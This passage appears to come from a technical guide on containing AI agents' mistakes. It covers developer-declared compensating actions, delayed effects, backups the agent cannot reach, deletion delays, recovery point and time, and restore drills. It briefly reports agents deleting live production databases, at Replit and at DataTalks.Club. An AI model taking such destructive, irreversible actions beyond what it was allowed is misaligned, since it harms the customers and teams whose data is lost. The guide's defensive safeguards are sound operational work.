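The main objection to relying on compensation is that it may fail when the team needs it. No action can make a recipient forget a message. A faulty compensating action can delete the wrong server, and revoking a key is too late if someone has already copied the data.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) addresses the problem of wrong actions by having developers, rather than the model, choose a compensating action for each tool. RAC logs the agent's actions and, after a failure, runs the declared compensations in reverse order. This is more predictable than asking an agent that has just made a mistake to work out the repair. It doesn't help if a developer declared the wrong action or someone else has since changed the data.

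When an action has no compensating action, Planarian refuses the request, and the five-plane architecture requires explicit authorisation. Both prevent surprises, but a team that publishes packages and emails customers can't refuse every irreversible action. Someone will have to approve some of them, which brings in all the weaknesses of human approval.

Only delaying an effect solves the problem of catching it too late. Cordon's outbox does this, as does a mail queue that holds messages for ten minutes. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the action before it takes effect.

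The objection is therefore strongest for messages and secrets, which people can't take back. It is weaker for cloud infrastructure, where creating and deleting a server are opposite operations. For stored data, a team shouldn't depend on compensation at all, because a good backup can restore the contents without anyone working out how to reverse the agent's actions.

### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

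Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them. They should therefore be kept in a separate cloud account, with credentials that the agent and its tools never receive. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new copies but not to delete old ones. A live replica, a second database that copies every change, isn't a substitute, because if an agent empties a table, the replica's copy is usually emptied within seconds.

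A deletion delay keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period, such as seven days. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten or skip the delay. The period must also be longer than the team normally takes to notice a loss. A 48-hour delay may expire over a long weekend, but a longer one uses more storage and may conflict with a duty to erase personal data promptly.

Separate production and test environments make many restores unnecessary. Replit introduced this separation after its agent deleted live data. The agent can first run a migration on a test copy, with customers' personal details removed, so the team can see how long it takes and what it breaks. The test environment needs its own credentials, or the agent may still reach production from it.

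Two measures describe how well a team can recover. The recovery point is how much recent data the team may lose, expressed as a length of time. The recovery time is how long the service stays unavailable.

In an invented example, a shop receives 200 orders an hour and backs up its database at 2 a.m. every day. An agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. If the shop has no other backup, it loses 15 hours of data, or 3,000 orders. Its recovery point is 24 hours, because the deletion could have happened just before the next backup.

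Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss. The database logs every change, and the team copies the log to separate storage, perhaps every five minutes. To recover, the team restores the nightly backup and replays the log up to just before the deletion. The shop then loses at most five minutes of data, or about 17 orders.

The recovery time includes much more than copying the data back:

| Step | Time |
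|---|---|
| Notice the deletion | 30 minutes |
| Work out when it happened and choose a restore point | 45 minutes |
| Create a new database server | 10 minutes |
| Copy 500 GB at 200 MB a second | 42 minutes |
| Replay the log | 30 minutes |
| Check the data and reconnect the shop | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | **3 hours 7 minutes** |

Faster storage would speed up only one of these steps. In this example, a good audit log could save more time, because the team could use it to find exactly when the deletion happened.

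Recovery is harder when the damage is discovered late. Suppose the agent corrupts the price table at 2 p.m. and nobody notices until 5 p.m., after customers have placed another 600 orders. Restoring the whole database to 1:59 p.m. would repair the prices but erase those orders. The team should instead restore the old version to a second database and copy only the price table back to the live one. The team would still have to correct any orders that used the wrong prices.

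In a restore drill, the team tests its plan by restoring a real backup to an empty environment, starting the application, comparing record counts and timing the recovery. With monthly drills, a backup that silently stops working will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. Grigorev's nightly restore, which he set up after losing the DataTalks.Club database, shortens that to about half a day.

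The people running the recovery drill should use only the credentials and instructions they would still have if the production environment were lost. Otherwise, they may not discover until a real incident that the key to decrypt the backup was stored only on the server the agent deleted.
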